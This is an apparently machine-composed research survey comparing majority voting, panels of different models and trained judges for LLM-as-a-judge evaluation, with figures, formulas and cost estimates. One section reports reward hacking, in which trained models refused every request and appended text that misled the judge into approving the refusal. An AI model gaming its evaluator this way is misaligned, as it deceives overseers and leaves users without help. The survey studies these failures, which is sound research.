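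In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) reports a much better result for panels. Four models (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) each attempted each problem once, without seeing the others' work, and the panel's answer was the most common one. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, this panel scored 70.0%, while a vote over 32 samples from Qwen3-235B scored 43.3%.

Averaged over five benchmarks, the error correlation was 0.68 between samples of one model, 0.52 between three Qwen models, and 0.47 between models from different families. Four models from different families are therefore worth 1.66 effective votes, while 32 samples of one model are worth only 1.45.

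But Qwen was a weak choice for resampling on AIME. The next table adds Liu's results for DeepSeek-V3.2, another panel member. OlympiadBench contains olympiad problems, and MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice questions on many subjects, with up to ten options each.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-235B, 12 samples | DeepSeek-V3.2, 12 samples | Four models, one answer each |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 36.7 | 63.3 | 70.0 |
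| AIME 2025 | 33.3 | 53.3 | 43.3 |
| MATH-500 | 95.2 | 94.4 | 95.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 65.4 | 72.1 | 73.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 33.3 | 28.8 | 36.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 43.8 | 42.5 | 45.8 |
| GSM8K | 96.7 | 97.2 | 97.3 |

Over the two AIME sets together, resampling DeepSeek solved 35 of 60 problems and the panel solved 34. The panel led only slightly on most of the other sets, but it used a third as many calls. The GPQA scores are suspiciously low for models this strong, and the grader may have rejected some correct answers. In two of the six GPQA problems where the whole panel was marked wrong, its answers were correct but in a different format.

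Liu also ran a comparison that holds average accuracy fixed. Each of the four models answered k times, a vote was taken among its own answers, and the accuracy of these votes was averaged over the models. This was compared with the accuracy of a vote among k different models, averaged over every possible group. On AIME 2024, the mixed groups did better by 13.3 points with two votes, 16.7 with three and 12.5 with four. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, their advantage ranged from −0.8 to 3.6 points. Mixing models can therefore help even when it doesn't bring in stronger ones, but the large gains come from one set of 30 problems.

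### How both results can hold

Liu's panel looks better than the nine judges even though its errors are more correlated, with an average correlation of 0.47 compared with 0.391. Much of the difference in results comes from the baseline. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* compares the panel with its best member, while Liu mostly compares it with resampling one member or with an average member. Liu acknowledges that the panel doesn't beat its strongest member when the members are very unequal. On a set of programming problems, the panel passed 90.9% and its best member 93.3%. Both studies support the conclusion that a panel usually beats its average member but often doesn't beat its best one.

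The number of possible answers also matters. Liu uses the same beta model of difficulty and adds s, the chance that a model that errs gives the most popular wrong answer. If M models have average accuracy a and error correlation ρ, the chance that they all agree on that answer is

sᴹ × Π [(1 − a)c + j] / (c + j), for j from 0 to M − 1, where c = 1/ρ − 1.

If four models are each right 70% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.47, the chance that all four err is 11.4%, compared with 0.8% if their errors were independent. When judges choose between two verdicts, those who err all give the same wrong verdict, so the panel is unanimously wrong on 11.4% of items. When a problem has several possible wrong answers and only half of all errors land on the most popular one, the figure falls to 0.7%. The same error correlation therefore produces many more unanimous errors in a panel of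 judges than in a panel of problem solvers.

Liu's measurements mostly fit this pattern. The four models all gave the same wrong answer on 0.4% of MATH-500 problems, 3.0% of GPQA problems and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro questions. Their unanimous answers were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500 but only 70.2% of the time on MMLU-Pro. In one GPQA case, all four gave an enthalpy per mole, 1,900 kJ/mol, when the expected answer was the enthalpy per gram.

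Finally, Liu's panel members solved the problems themselves rather than judging solutions. On five of the seven benchmarks, having Qwen3-235B score its own 12 candidate solutions from 0 to 10 and choosing the highest-scoring one was less accurate than a plain vote. If models can work out an item's answer, a panel may do better by solving the item than by judging proposed answers. This isn't possible when the question is which response people would prefer.

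### Learning which agreements count

A plain vote treats agreement between near-duplicates as if it were agreement between strangers. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, correct for this with a model that physicists use for interacting magnets. Each judge's vote J is 1 or 0, and the rule returns 1 if the following score is positive:

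score = b + Σ aⱼJⱼ + Σ cⱼₖJⱼJₖ.

Here aⱼ is the weight of judge j's vote, and cⱼₖ counts only when judges j and k both vote 1. The term cⱼₖ measures how much more strongly the two tend to vote together when the true label is 1 than when it is 0. If that tendency is the same for both labels for every pair, every cⱼₖ is zero and the best rule is an ordinary weighted vote, though its weights must still account for the dependence between judges.

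If the judges' tendency to agree depends on the correct label, a weighted vote can fail completely. Suppose two judges each vote 1 half of the time whatever the label, but always agree when the label is 1 and always disagree when it is 0. Neither vote alone gives any information about the label, so weighting them is useless, but checking whether they match gives the right label every time.

Dependence between judges can change how much weight each one gets. In an example invented by Balasubramanian and colleagues, judges 1 and 3 tend to vote alike, and judge 2 tends to vote against them. The table gives the weights that follow from the example's numbers.

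| Rule | Start (b) | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming independence | 5.3 | −3.3 | 3.1 | −5.0 |
| Allowing for dependence | 5.2 | −0.3 | −2.1 | −6.3 |

If judge 1 votes 0 and the others vote 1, the independent rule gives a score of 3.4, or a 97% probability that the label is 1. The correct score is −3.2, or 4%. The rules differ mainly over judge 2, whose vote of 1 is evidence for label 0 once the other judges' votes are known. On its own, that vote is evidence for label 1, because judge 2 votes 1 on 38% of items with label 1 and only 3% of items with label 0. But when the label is 0, judges 1 and 3 nearly always vote 1, which makes judge 2 more likely to vote 0.

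This reversal is dramatic, but that combination of votes would occur on only one item in 400. Over all combinations, the correct rule is right 86.2% of the time and the independent rule 83.8%.

The gains on real data were larger. Ten judges decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic, and whether a summary was correct. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Every rule except the plain vote learned its settings from 1,000 to 3,000 items without gold labels.

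| Rule | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority | 80.4 | 69.5 | 56.1 |
| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 82.0 | 69.4 | 73.7 |
| Same dependence for both labels | 89.9 | 78.0 | 80.6 |
| Different dependence for each label | 91.2 | 79.2 | 80.1 |

These results undercut the claim in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that no weighting scheme could recover more from a correlated panel. The effective number of votes is calculated as if every vote counts equally, so it doesn't limit how much a rule can gain from the pattern of agreement among judges. However, Balasubramanian and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the best single judge, which may have matched their method. About half of the summaries were correct, so the majority vote's accuracy of 56.1% suggests that the judges gave most summaries the same verdict, whether or not the summaries were correct.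 Most of the improvement on the summaries came from estimating each judge's error rates, before accounting for dependence between judges.

*Learning to Trust the Crowd* (Kallem, 2026) compared a learned rule for combining answers with the best single model. The rule was a small network that combined answers from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using how similar the answers were, how good the reasoning looked and which model wrote each one. It was 4.6 points more accurate than the best of the three models and 8.1 points more accurate than a majority vote, so the majority vote was again less accurate than the best model. The network needed about 3,200 questions with known answers.

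### When the whole panel agrees and is wrong

A unanimous count gives no warning of a shared error, but the risk score from *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, called SCUR, sometimes can. It comes from a model of the probabilities behind the votes, in which each judge's preference depends on the item, the judge's own leaning, and conditions such as the order of the responses. The model gives three signals for each item:

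- U is high when the judges' predicted preferences average close to 50/50.
- C is high when judges are unsure, or when a judge's stated probability differs from what the other judges' responses would predict.
- S is high when swapping the responses or changing the rubric would shift the preference.

Each signal becomes a percentile z between 0 and 1 by comparison with other unlabelled items, and the score combines them:

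SCUR = 1 − [(1 − z_U)(1 − z_C)(1 − z_S)]^(1/3).

One very high percentile is enough to produce a high score. In one comparison of chatbot responses, every judge chose A but the human label was B. The percentiles for U and C were only 0.65 and 0.48, but the value of S was among the highest in about 5,200 reference items, so the score was 0.967.

The hardest test compared items with the same judges on each side of the vote. SCUR scored a panel error higher than a correct verdict 69% of the time. The uncertainty of the panel's average probability did so 61% of the time, and guessing would do so 50% of the time. On the chatbot comparisons, the panel was wrong on 34.3% of all items and on 19.5% of the half with the lowest SCUR scores.

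A low score doesn't guarantee that the judgement is correct, because all three signals stay low if every judge confidently gives the same wrong answer and changing the order or rubric doesn't change that answer. The score also requires access to token probabilities, and the fullest version used five judges under six conditions, or 30 calls per item.

### Spending the same budget

None of these studies compares a strong judge sampled n times with n different judges at the same price. The beta model gives a rough answer for two verdicts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that the beta model predicted votes over one judge's samples well, with a median error of 0.8 points on LLMBar. The table gives the predicted accuracy in per cent, assuming an error correlation of 0.7 between samples of one judge, as for MiniMax, and 0.4 between different judges, as on MNLI.

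| Judges | 1 call | 3 calls | 9 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge that is right 85% of the time | 85.0 | 85.5 | 85.7 |
| Different judges averaging 85% | 85.0 | 87.3 | 88.7 |
| Different judges averaging 80% | 80.0 | 82.5 | 84.0 |

If the judges are equally good and cost the same, different models are the better use of extra calls. But a panel of three must average about 82.6% accuracy to match one call to the 85% judge, and a panel of nine must average about 81%. Adding weaker models to a strong judge can therefore cost more and do worse. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median score from three language models also did not clearly beat the most accurate single judge on any of seven sets.

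Using one better judge can improve accuracy more than either kind of voting. On LLMBar, one verdict from Qwen3-32B was right 67.8% of the time, against 48.2% for five votes from Qwen3-1.7B. The larger model needs roughly 19 times as much computation per token, but another 14 votes from the smaller one would hardly close the gap, because the errors in its votes have a correlation above 0.94.

With labels, it therefore makes sense to find the best judge first and add others only if the panel is more accurate than that judge alone on fresh items. Without labels, three judges of similar quality from different families are a sensible default, and the third is needed only when the first two disagree. For judges like those in the second row of the table, that happens on about 15% of items, so the panel uses 2.15 calls per item on average. Those disagreements include about half of the first judge's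 errors. A second sample from the first judge would disagree with its first on only 8% of items, and those disagreements would include about a quarter of its errors.

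## Does training the judge beat sampling from an untrained one?

In recent papers, training raised open models' scores as judges by roughly 4 to 16 points, while voting usually adds 0 to 4. Training therefore looks like the stronger method for anyone who has labels, though these papers compare the trained judge with a single verdict from the untrained one, so they don't show how much of the gain voting alone would have achieved.

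### How reinforcement learning trains a judge

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat the kinds of output that earn a reward. Most of the recent work on judges uses an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), or a close variant:

1. Take an item with a gold label, such as two solutions to a mathematics problem, one right and one wrong.
2. Sample a group of judgements, often eight, each with its own chain of thought and verdict.
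3. Give each judgement a reward r, for example 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Compare each reward with the rest of the group: advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.
5. Adjust the model so that the tokens in judgements with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely, while limiting the size of each change.

Nobody has to label the reasoning itself. If a chain of thought tends to end in the right verdict, the reward strengthens it.

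Suppose a judge is right in two of eight samples. The two correct judgements get an advantage of +1.73 and the six wrong ones −0.58, so training strengthens the reasoning that led to the correct verdicts. A majority vote over the same samples would discard those verdicts. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and the judge learns nothing from the item. Like voting, then, this kind of training relies on items where verdicts vary, but it uses the label to decide which verdicts to favour. Its drawback is that what the judge learns must carry over to new items, whereas voting is applied directly to the item being judged.

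*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a more elaborate reward to train judges that score two responses from 1 to 10. If the gold scores are 8 and 5, a judge that returns exactly those scores earns 4.2 points: 1 for the correct format, 2 for the right order, 1 for exact scores and 0.2 for a gap at least as wide as the gold one. Scores of 9 and 5 earn 3.8, and scores of 5 and 8 earn −0.5.

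Training labels can be generated automatically. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, built 22,000 training pairs this way. For mathematics problems, the worse response was a solution with the wrong final answer. For ordinary chat requests, a model altered the request, and its answer to the altered version served as the worse response to the original. To discourage position bias, they also tried rewarding the judge only if it chose correctly with the two responses shown in both orders.

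### Why resampling doesn't help a scalar reward model

Many reward models are scalar, meaning they read a request and a response and output one number instead of text. Developers usually train them to give the better response in each labelled pair the higher number. Scoring involves no randomness, so the same input always gets the same score, and averaging repeated scores doesn't change the result.

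In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also tested CLoud, a hybrid that writes a critique and then outputs a number. The critiques varied a lot between samples but the numbers hardly did, and averaging eight numbers raised accuracy only from 68.5% to 68.8%. Repeated sampling helps only when verdicts vary, so the researchers, mostly at the Chinese company DeepSeek, built a judge that writes its scores as text.

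### DeepSeek-GRM

The judge, DeepSeek-GRM (GRM stands for "generative reward model"), is Google's open model Gemma-2-27B with further training as a judge. For each request, it first writes its own principles, meaning the criteria that matter for that request. It then critiques each response against those principles and scores it from 1 to 10.

Training had two stages. In the first, the judge learned from judgements that agreed with the gold labels. The researchers sampled three judgements per item, threw away the wrong ones, and dropped items where all three were right because those items were too easy. The second stage was reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the judge gave the best response the highest score and −1 if it didn't.

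DeepSeek-GRM combines several samples by adding up their scores. Suppose three samples score two responses 7 and 7, 6 and 8, and 8 and 7. The first sample is a tie, but the totals are 21 and 22, so the second response wins. Different samples may use different principles, so the total can reflect more criteria than any one judgement.

A second trained model then filters the votes. It reads each set of principles and critiques and predicts whether the judgement is correct. Only the half of the judgements it rates highest count towards the total. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over four test sets. The first column uses greedy decoding and the others use a temperature of 0.5.

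| Judge | One greedy verdict | One sampled verdict | 8 votes | 32 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline judge choosing between two responses | 67.8 | 67.0 | 67.6 | – |
| DeepSeek-GRM, first stage only | 68.8 | 67.8 | 69.3 | – |
| DeepSeek-GRM, both stages | 69.9 | 67.9 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM with filtered votes | – | – | 72.0 | 72.8 |

Voting adds 0.6 points for the baseline in the first row and 2.7 for DeepSeek-GRM, but both judges were trained. According to the paper's appendix, the baseline went through the same two stages of training as DeepSeek-GRM, except that it could use only paired responses in the second. The two judges differ mainly in format. The baseline names a winner, while DeepSeek-GRM writes principles and gives scores, which preserve the margin when added up. Weighting the baseline's votes by token probabilities, which also preserves some of the margin, raised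 its result with eight votes from 67.6% to 68.1%.

The second and third rows give a cleaner test, because they differ only in whether the judge was trained with reinforcement learning. Going from one sampled verdict to eight added 1.5 points without that training and 2.7 points with it, so training may make each extra sample more useful. The best results combine training and voting, so training doesn't make voting redundant.

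However, the size of this effect depends on whether voting is compared with a single sampled verdict or a single greedy one. After reinforcement learning, a sampled verdict was 2.0 points less accurate than a greedy one, so most of the 2.7-point gain from voting only recovered accuracy lost by sampling. Compared with one greedy verdict, eight votes added 0.5 points before reinforcement learning and 0.7 after it.

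These rows also allow a nearly direct comparison between training and sampling. Eight votes from the judge with only the first stage of training reached 69.3%, while one greedy verdict after reinforcement learning reached 69.9% with about an eighth of the compute per item. However, the difference is small, and both judges had already had a lot of training.

The filter added more than going from eight votes to 32 did, but it is a second trained judge, a scalar model, so its gain doesn't come from voting alone. The more the outcome depends on the filter, the more the results resemble a scalar model's. Keeping only the judgement it scored highest out of 32 raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.2% on pairs with a checkable answer, where a separate scalar model scored 66.7%. On a broader test of helpfulness and harmlessness, the same change lowered accuracy from 69.7% to 65.2%, and the separate scalar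 model scored 57.9%. Keeping half of the judgements avoided that loss.

Liu and colleagues also compared voting with using a larger model. On RewardBench, 32 votes from the 27-billion-parameter judge scored 88.5%, and a single verdict from a 671-billion-parameter version scored 88.4%. The larger judge had no reinforcement learning and only 50,000 examples in the first stage, so it probably scored well below what it could have with full training.

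### Five other trained judges

A full comparison would need four numbers for each judge: its accuracy before and after training, each with and without voting. None of the main results tables for these judges includes the untrained judge's accuracy with voting. The next table gives the other three numbers where they exist. The scores use different scales, so they are comparable only within a row.

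| Judge | Starting model | Test | Untrained, one verdict | Trained, one verdict | Trained, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | Llama 3.1 8B | PPE | 55.5 | 59.8 | 61.3 (32 votes) |
| J1 | Llama 3.3 70B | PPE | 65.8 | 69.6 | 70.4 (32 votes) |
| DeepSeek-GRM | Gemma-2-27B | ReaLMistake | 65.8 | 72.2 | 74.4 (8 votes) |
| J4R | CompassJudger-7B | JudgeBench, both orders | 49.1 | 56.9 | 64.9 (30 votes) |
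| TIR-Judge | Qwen3-8B | PPE Correctness | 65.5 | 75.7 | – |
| JudgeLRM | Qwen2.5-7B | PandaLM | 59.8 | 75.1 | – |
| Think-J | Qwen2.5-32B | RewardBench | 86.5 | 90.5 | – |

PPE combines human preferences with pairs that have a checkable answer, and PPE Correctness includes only the checkable pairs. ReaLMistake tests how well a judge's scores separate single responses that contain an error from those that don't. PandaLM has human labels, and its score here is F1, which combines the share of the judge's verdicts that are right with the share of the human labels it finds.

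Training J1 added about four points at both sizes, and 32 votes then added 1.5 points for the smaller judge and 0.8 for the larger. Nearly all of the smaller judge's gain from voting came from pairs with a checkable answer. Voting raised its accuracy from 70.0% to 76.6% on mathematics, but only from 60.3% to 60.6% on human preferences. Voting may have helped with mathematics because the judge's errors there were random slips in calculation, while its errors on preferences were mostly systematic.

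*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge, TIR-Judge, to write and run Python code while judging. In one example, a user asks for a letter entirely in capitals that contains the letter O at least 40 times. The untrained Qwen3-8B counted by reading, found 23 in one response and 20 in the other, and chose the second because it supposedly had more. The trained judge ran a short program that counted 58 and 60 and showed that the second response wasn't all in capitals, so the judge chose the first. The untrained judge would probably miscount in most samples, so a majority vote would be unlikely to correct the error.

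Giving the untrained Qwen3-8B the same code tool raised its accuracy only from 65.5% to 65.7%, so the judge had to learn how to use it. A 4-billion-parameter version improved even more with training, from 60.4% to 76.3%. But Xu and colleagues trained with Qwen3's reasoning mode switched off. If the untrained judge also ran without it, switching it on might have produced some of the gain without training. Reasoning mode added about ten points on RewardBench in tests by Jayarao and colleagues.

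The gains on PandaLM show how much the training method can matter. Chen and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example judgements. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 59.8 to 68.0. With reinforcement learning, the score was 75.1. The judge was trained on labels from GPT-4 but tested against labels from people, so it learned more than GPT-4's habits.

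Training can also work with little data. Huang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Think-J*, selected 707 examples that were accurate, varied and hard enough for the judge to fail at least once in three attempts. Training Llama 3 8B to imitate a stronger model's judgements of these examples raised its RewardBench score from 68.8% to 76.5%. Further training on a larger preference set raised it to 84.1%. These final figures are slightly inflated because the main tables report whichever of two training methods did better.

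### More consistent or more accurate?

J4R has by far the table's largest gain from voting, eight points, but much of that gain comes from how verdicts are scored. In *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) count a verdict as correct only if the judge picks the right response in both orders. Their training method targets position bias. It samples 16 judgements in each order and compares them both within each order and across all 32, so the judge learns to treat the two orders as the same problem.

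The paper also reports how often each judge chose the same response in both orders. If every output contained a valid choice, the remaining figures follow by subtraction, in per cent of the JudgeBench pairs:

| Judge | Right in both orders | Changed with the order | Wrong in both orders | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompassJudger-7B, before training | 49.1 | 31.1 | 19.7 | 64.7 |
| J4R, after training | 56.9 | 18.9 | 24.3 | 66.3 |

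Ordinary accuracy, which counts each order separately, rose by only 1.6 points. Most of the 7.7-point gain on the stricter measure came from greater consistency, and the judge was also wrong in both orders more often. By the same calculation, ordinary accuracy on the paper's own larger benchmark rose from 53.4% to 54.8%. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) likewise found that fine-tuning made most specialised judges more robust.

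Voting could also raise the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders without changing ordinary accuracy. If votes settled the 18.9% of order-dependent pairs evenly between right and wrong, that share would rise by 9.4 points. The reported gain of 8.1 points therefore doesn't prove that voting improved J4R's ordinary accuracy.

Training can also make a judge worse. When Xu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to teach CompassJudger to imitate a larger model's judgements, its score on JudgeBench fell from 49.1% to 42.9%. J4R got better at judging reasoning but worse at judging helpfulness and safety, where its accuracy fell from 83.3% to 77.8%. Majority voting leaves the model unchanged, so it can't make the model worse at other tasks.

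A stronger judge may beat both methods on hard reasoning tasks. On the same test, one verdict from OpenAI's o1, now an old model, was right in both orders on 83.7% of pairs, compared with 64.9% for 30 votes from J4R. The trained judges in these papers are small, and the papers don't show whether similar training would help the strongest current models as much.

The only direct comparison between training and repeated sampling from an untrained model comes from a related task. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or abstain. Even when rewarded using the answer key, the trained models were no better at choosing which new questions to answer than the untrained model was when it sampled 32 answers and abstained if they disagreed. This result may not transfer to judges, which can learn general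 skills such as checking a calculation. But it shows why the missing comparison for judges matters, since a trained model can do much better than a single sample from an untrained model without beating 32 samples.

### When another model trains against the judge

A judge's errors matter more when its verdicts are used as rewards to train another model, because that model can learn to exploit those errors. Researchers call it reward hacking when the model's score rises without its answers improving.

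*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale, tested whether judges that do well on a benchmark also provide good rewards for training. The researchers used the open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to match its scores. They then trained other models using these judges' scores as rewards and checked the results with gpt-oss-120b.

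Agreement with the gold standard poorly predicted whether a model "held up", meaning that gpt-oss-120b also gave it high scores by the end of training. The table shows agreement beyond chance, where 100 is perfect.

| Judge | Agreement | Models trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, scores without reasoning | 87.8 | reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, but with written criteria | 89.7 | reward hacking |
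| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, first imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | held up |

The last two judges scored less than one point apart on the benchmark but led to opposite results. Using the untrained Qwen3-4B as the judge improved the other models very little.

But the models that held up hadn't become more helpful. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 responses from one of them, and in every one the model refused the request and added text that misled the judge into approving the refusal. The trick also worked on gpt-oss-120b, even after the researchers rewrote its prompt to guard against it. A similar model, trained with a judge that compares pairs of responses, fooled GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark. This model, a version of the small Llama 3.1 8B, scored 90.8% for creative writing, just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%.

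The study didn't test whether several votes per response would help. Extra votes probably wouldn't help much against a trick that works this reliably, since a model in training benefits most from the errors the judge makes every time.

Yue and Vance found a version of the same problem that was harder to detect. One judge wrongly rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The model trained on that judge's verdicts then refused to answer 98% of new questions of that kind, but neither its overall accuracy nor its overall abstention rate showed this.

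### What training and sampling cost

Training costs a lot once, while voting costs a little more on every item. If training costs F in total, including labels, and one verdict costs c, then replacing n votes with one verdict from a trained judge pays off after

F / ((n − 1) × c) items.

The Meta and Yale study gives enough detail to estimate the computing part of F for a small reasoning judge. The first stage took two or three passes through the data, at about 10 hours each on 8 Nvidia A100 chips. Reinforcement learning then took 20 to 40 hours on 32 chips, bringing the total to 800 to 1,520 chip-hours. Training DeepSeek-GRM, which is larger and started from a model without any instruction training, took 34.8 hours on 128 chips, or about 4,450 chip-hours, not counting the filter.

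As an illustration, suppose training takes 1,500 chip-hours at $2 each, or $3,000. Labels are free if they come from problems with known answers, or cost $10,000 if people label 10,000 pairs at $1 each. Suppose one chip produces 10,000 short verdicts an hour, so each verdict costs $0.0002. The table shows how many items the trained judge must handle before it becomes cheaper than voting.

| Votes replaced by one verdict | Free labels | Paid labels |
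|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5 million | 32.5 million |
| 8 | 2.1 million | 9.3 million |
| 32 | 480,000 | 2.1 million |

Eight votes on each of 1,000 items would cost $1.60 in total, so training a judge for that job alone makes no sense. Longer items lower the break-even point. If each prompt were 25 times as long, as with some coding transcripts, replacing eight votes with a trained judge would pay off after about 86,000 items, assuming that labels were free and training cost no more. Training would cost more, though, so the actual break-even point would be higher. Stopping early when the first votes agree also raises the break-even point, because it makes voting cheaper. Trained judges tend to write more, which raises it further. J4R's outputs grew by nearly half during training, so each of its verdicts costs more than one from the original model.

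The calculation also assumes that both options are equally accurate. If training adds ten points of accuracy and voting adds two, training may be worth its cost well before it becomes cheaper than voting. If the judge's main fault is its threshold for declaring a tie, calibrating the vote with 50 to 100 labels may be enough. Most users of commercial models can't train them this way, so their realistic alternative to voting is often a smaller open judge.

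Training the judge compares better with repeated sampling when the judge is used to train another model, because that takes millions of verdicts. In the Meta and Yale study, running the judge for each such training run occupied 32 chips for about 120 hours, or 3,840 chip-hours. If those chips were fully busy, a second vote on every response would have taken another 3,840 chip-hours, at least two and a half times as many as training the judge took.

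Voting can also be done once, during training, rather than for each new judgement. Yue and Vance rewarded a model for giving the answer that most of its own samples from before training agreed on. This needed no labels and no judge, and the model earned as much reward as one trained with the answer key. Training a judge this way would make its majority verdict its usual single verdict, including on items where the majority is wrong.

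## What is gained by training judge and checker models together?

A model that trains on its own majority answers also learns the majority's errors. Co-training is meant to prevent this by improving a judge or checker alongside the solver, the model that answers the questions. In the papers that test this, co-trained solvers scored a few points higher than solvers trained on majority answers alone, and the checkers usually improved too. But none of these papers shows that a co-trained judge beats its untrained version when both use the same amount of computation per item.

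### Majority answers as training labels

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on questions without known answers. The model writes 64 solutions to each question, and the most common answer becomes the label. A solution gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. Training uses GRPO, as it did for most of the judges in the previous section.

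The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of a single sampled answer before and after training. AMC is the competition that qualifies American students for AIME.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

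Zuo and colleagues trained each model on the test questions themselves, without the answers. They report that a single answer from the trained model was more accurate than the original majority vote. It could at best have matched that vote if training had only taught the model to give its original majority answers more consistently. Presumably, reasoning that works on one question carries over to others and changes some of the majorities. The training took a lot of compute, though. On AIME, 80 passes with 64 solutions each come to 5,120 solutions per question.

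R-Zero also needs no existing questions. One copy of a model writes questions, another copy answers them, and the majority answer again serves as the label (as described in *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026). In that paper's tests, R-Zero's scores peaked after two rounds of training and then fell.

### How a shared error takes hold

Suppose the right answer to a problem is 25, and ten solutions give 40 four times, 25 three times and three other answers once each. The majority vote then makes 40 the label, so training rewards the four solutions that reached 40 and gives nothing to the three correct ones. It also gives nothing to the other three solutions, which are wrong, so three of the ten rewards are right even though the label is wrong.

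More generally, if L is the share of problems with a right label,

reward accuracy = L + (1 − L) × s,

where s is the share of solutions, on the wrongly labelled problems, that give neither the label nor the right answer. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, tracked both kinds of accuracy while training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on majority answers. Label accuracy stayed at around 70%, but reward accuracy fell from about 95% to about 80%. By the formula, s must have dropped from roughly 0.83 to 0.33. The model was scattering its wrong answers less and less, and more of its rewards went to errors. Pan and colleagues call this the consensus trap.

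For a judge with two possible verdicts, s is zero from the start, because any verdict that differs from a wrong label is right. Every reward on a wrongly labelled item is therefore wrong. This makes majority labels riskier for training judges than for training solvers, and the good results on mathematics may not carry over.

Several papers try to improve the labels. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only when agreement is strong, and *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to catch popular wrong answers. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues against using a single label, since it discards the rest of the answer distribution. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate random from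 systematic error in a majority label. Their method targets only the random error, because systematic error generally can't be identified without outside supervision.

### One round of CoVerRL

CoVerRL goes after the systematic error anyway, using the model's own ability to check solutions. One model plays both solver and checker. A round of training on one problem works like this:

1. The model writes 32 solutions, and the most common answer becomes the provisional label.
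2. As checker, the model reads up to eight of the solutions that reached this answer and calls each one correct or wrong.
3. Unless more than half of these checks approve, the procedure drops the problem for this round.
4. The model then checks a solution that reached the least common answer, making as many checks as in step 2.
5. After every check that ends in "wrong", the model writes six revised solutions.
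6. Solutions and revisions earn a reward for matching the label. Checks earn one for approving the majority's solutions or rejecting the solution with the rarest answer. The model trains on all of these together.

Suppose 20 of the 32 solutions give the answer 33 and only one gives 12. If five of eight checks approve the solutions that reached 33, the problem stays in training, which rewards those five checks and any check that rejects the solution that reached 12. If only four approve, the model learns nothing from the problem.

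The training uses no outside information. A wrong majority answer is dropped only if the checker already finds fault with it, and if the checker approves the answer, training rewards the checker for approving. One of Pan and colleagues' examples shows how this can go wrong. The problem asks for the angle between two lines, which is 90 degrees. A sign error in the solution led to about 114 degrees, but the solution then gave 120 as the answer. The checker rejected it only because 120 didn't match the calculation. The checker had made the same sign error, so it would probably have approved an answer of 114.

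### Labels, checker and solver

Label accuracy for Qwen3-1.7B-Base rose from about 75% to 88% during joint training, compared with roughly 70% for majority-only training. Much of the difference comes from the checker dropping problems. By the end, it was filtering out nearly half of the wrong samples and about 5% of the right ones, which alone would raise label accuracy from 70% to about 82%. The remaining rise suggests that the majority answers also became more accurate.

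The next table gives the checker's accuracy in per cent on the model's own solutions, before and after CoVerRL.

| Model | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 55.8 → 81.2 | 28.5 → 64.4 | 11.7 → 48.9 | 38.7 → 57.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.0 → 77.2 | 50.9 → 76.2 | 55.8 → 75.6 | 56.9 → 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.0 → 86.5 | 30.9 → 70.9 | 12.9 → 58.8 | 35.7 → 58.4 |

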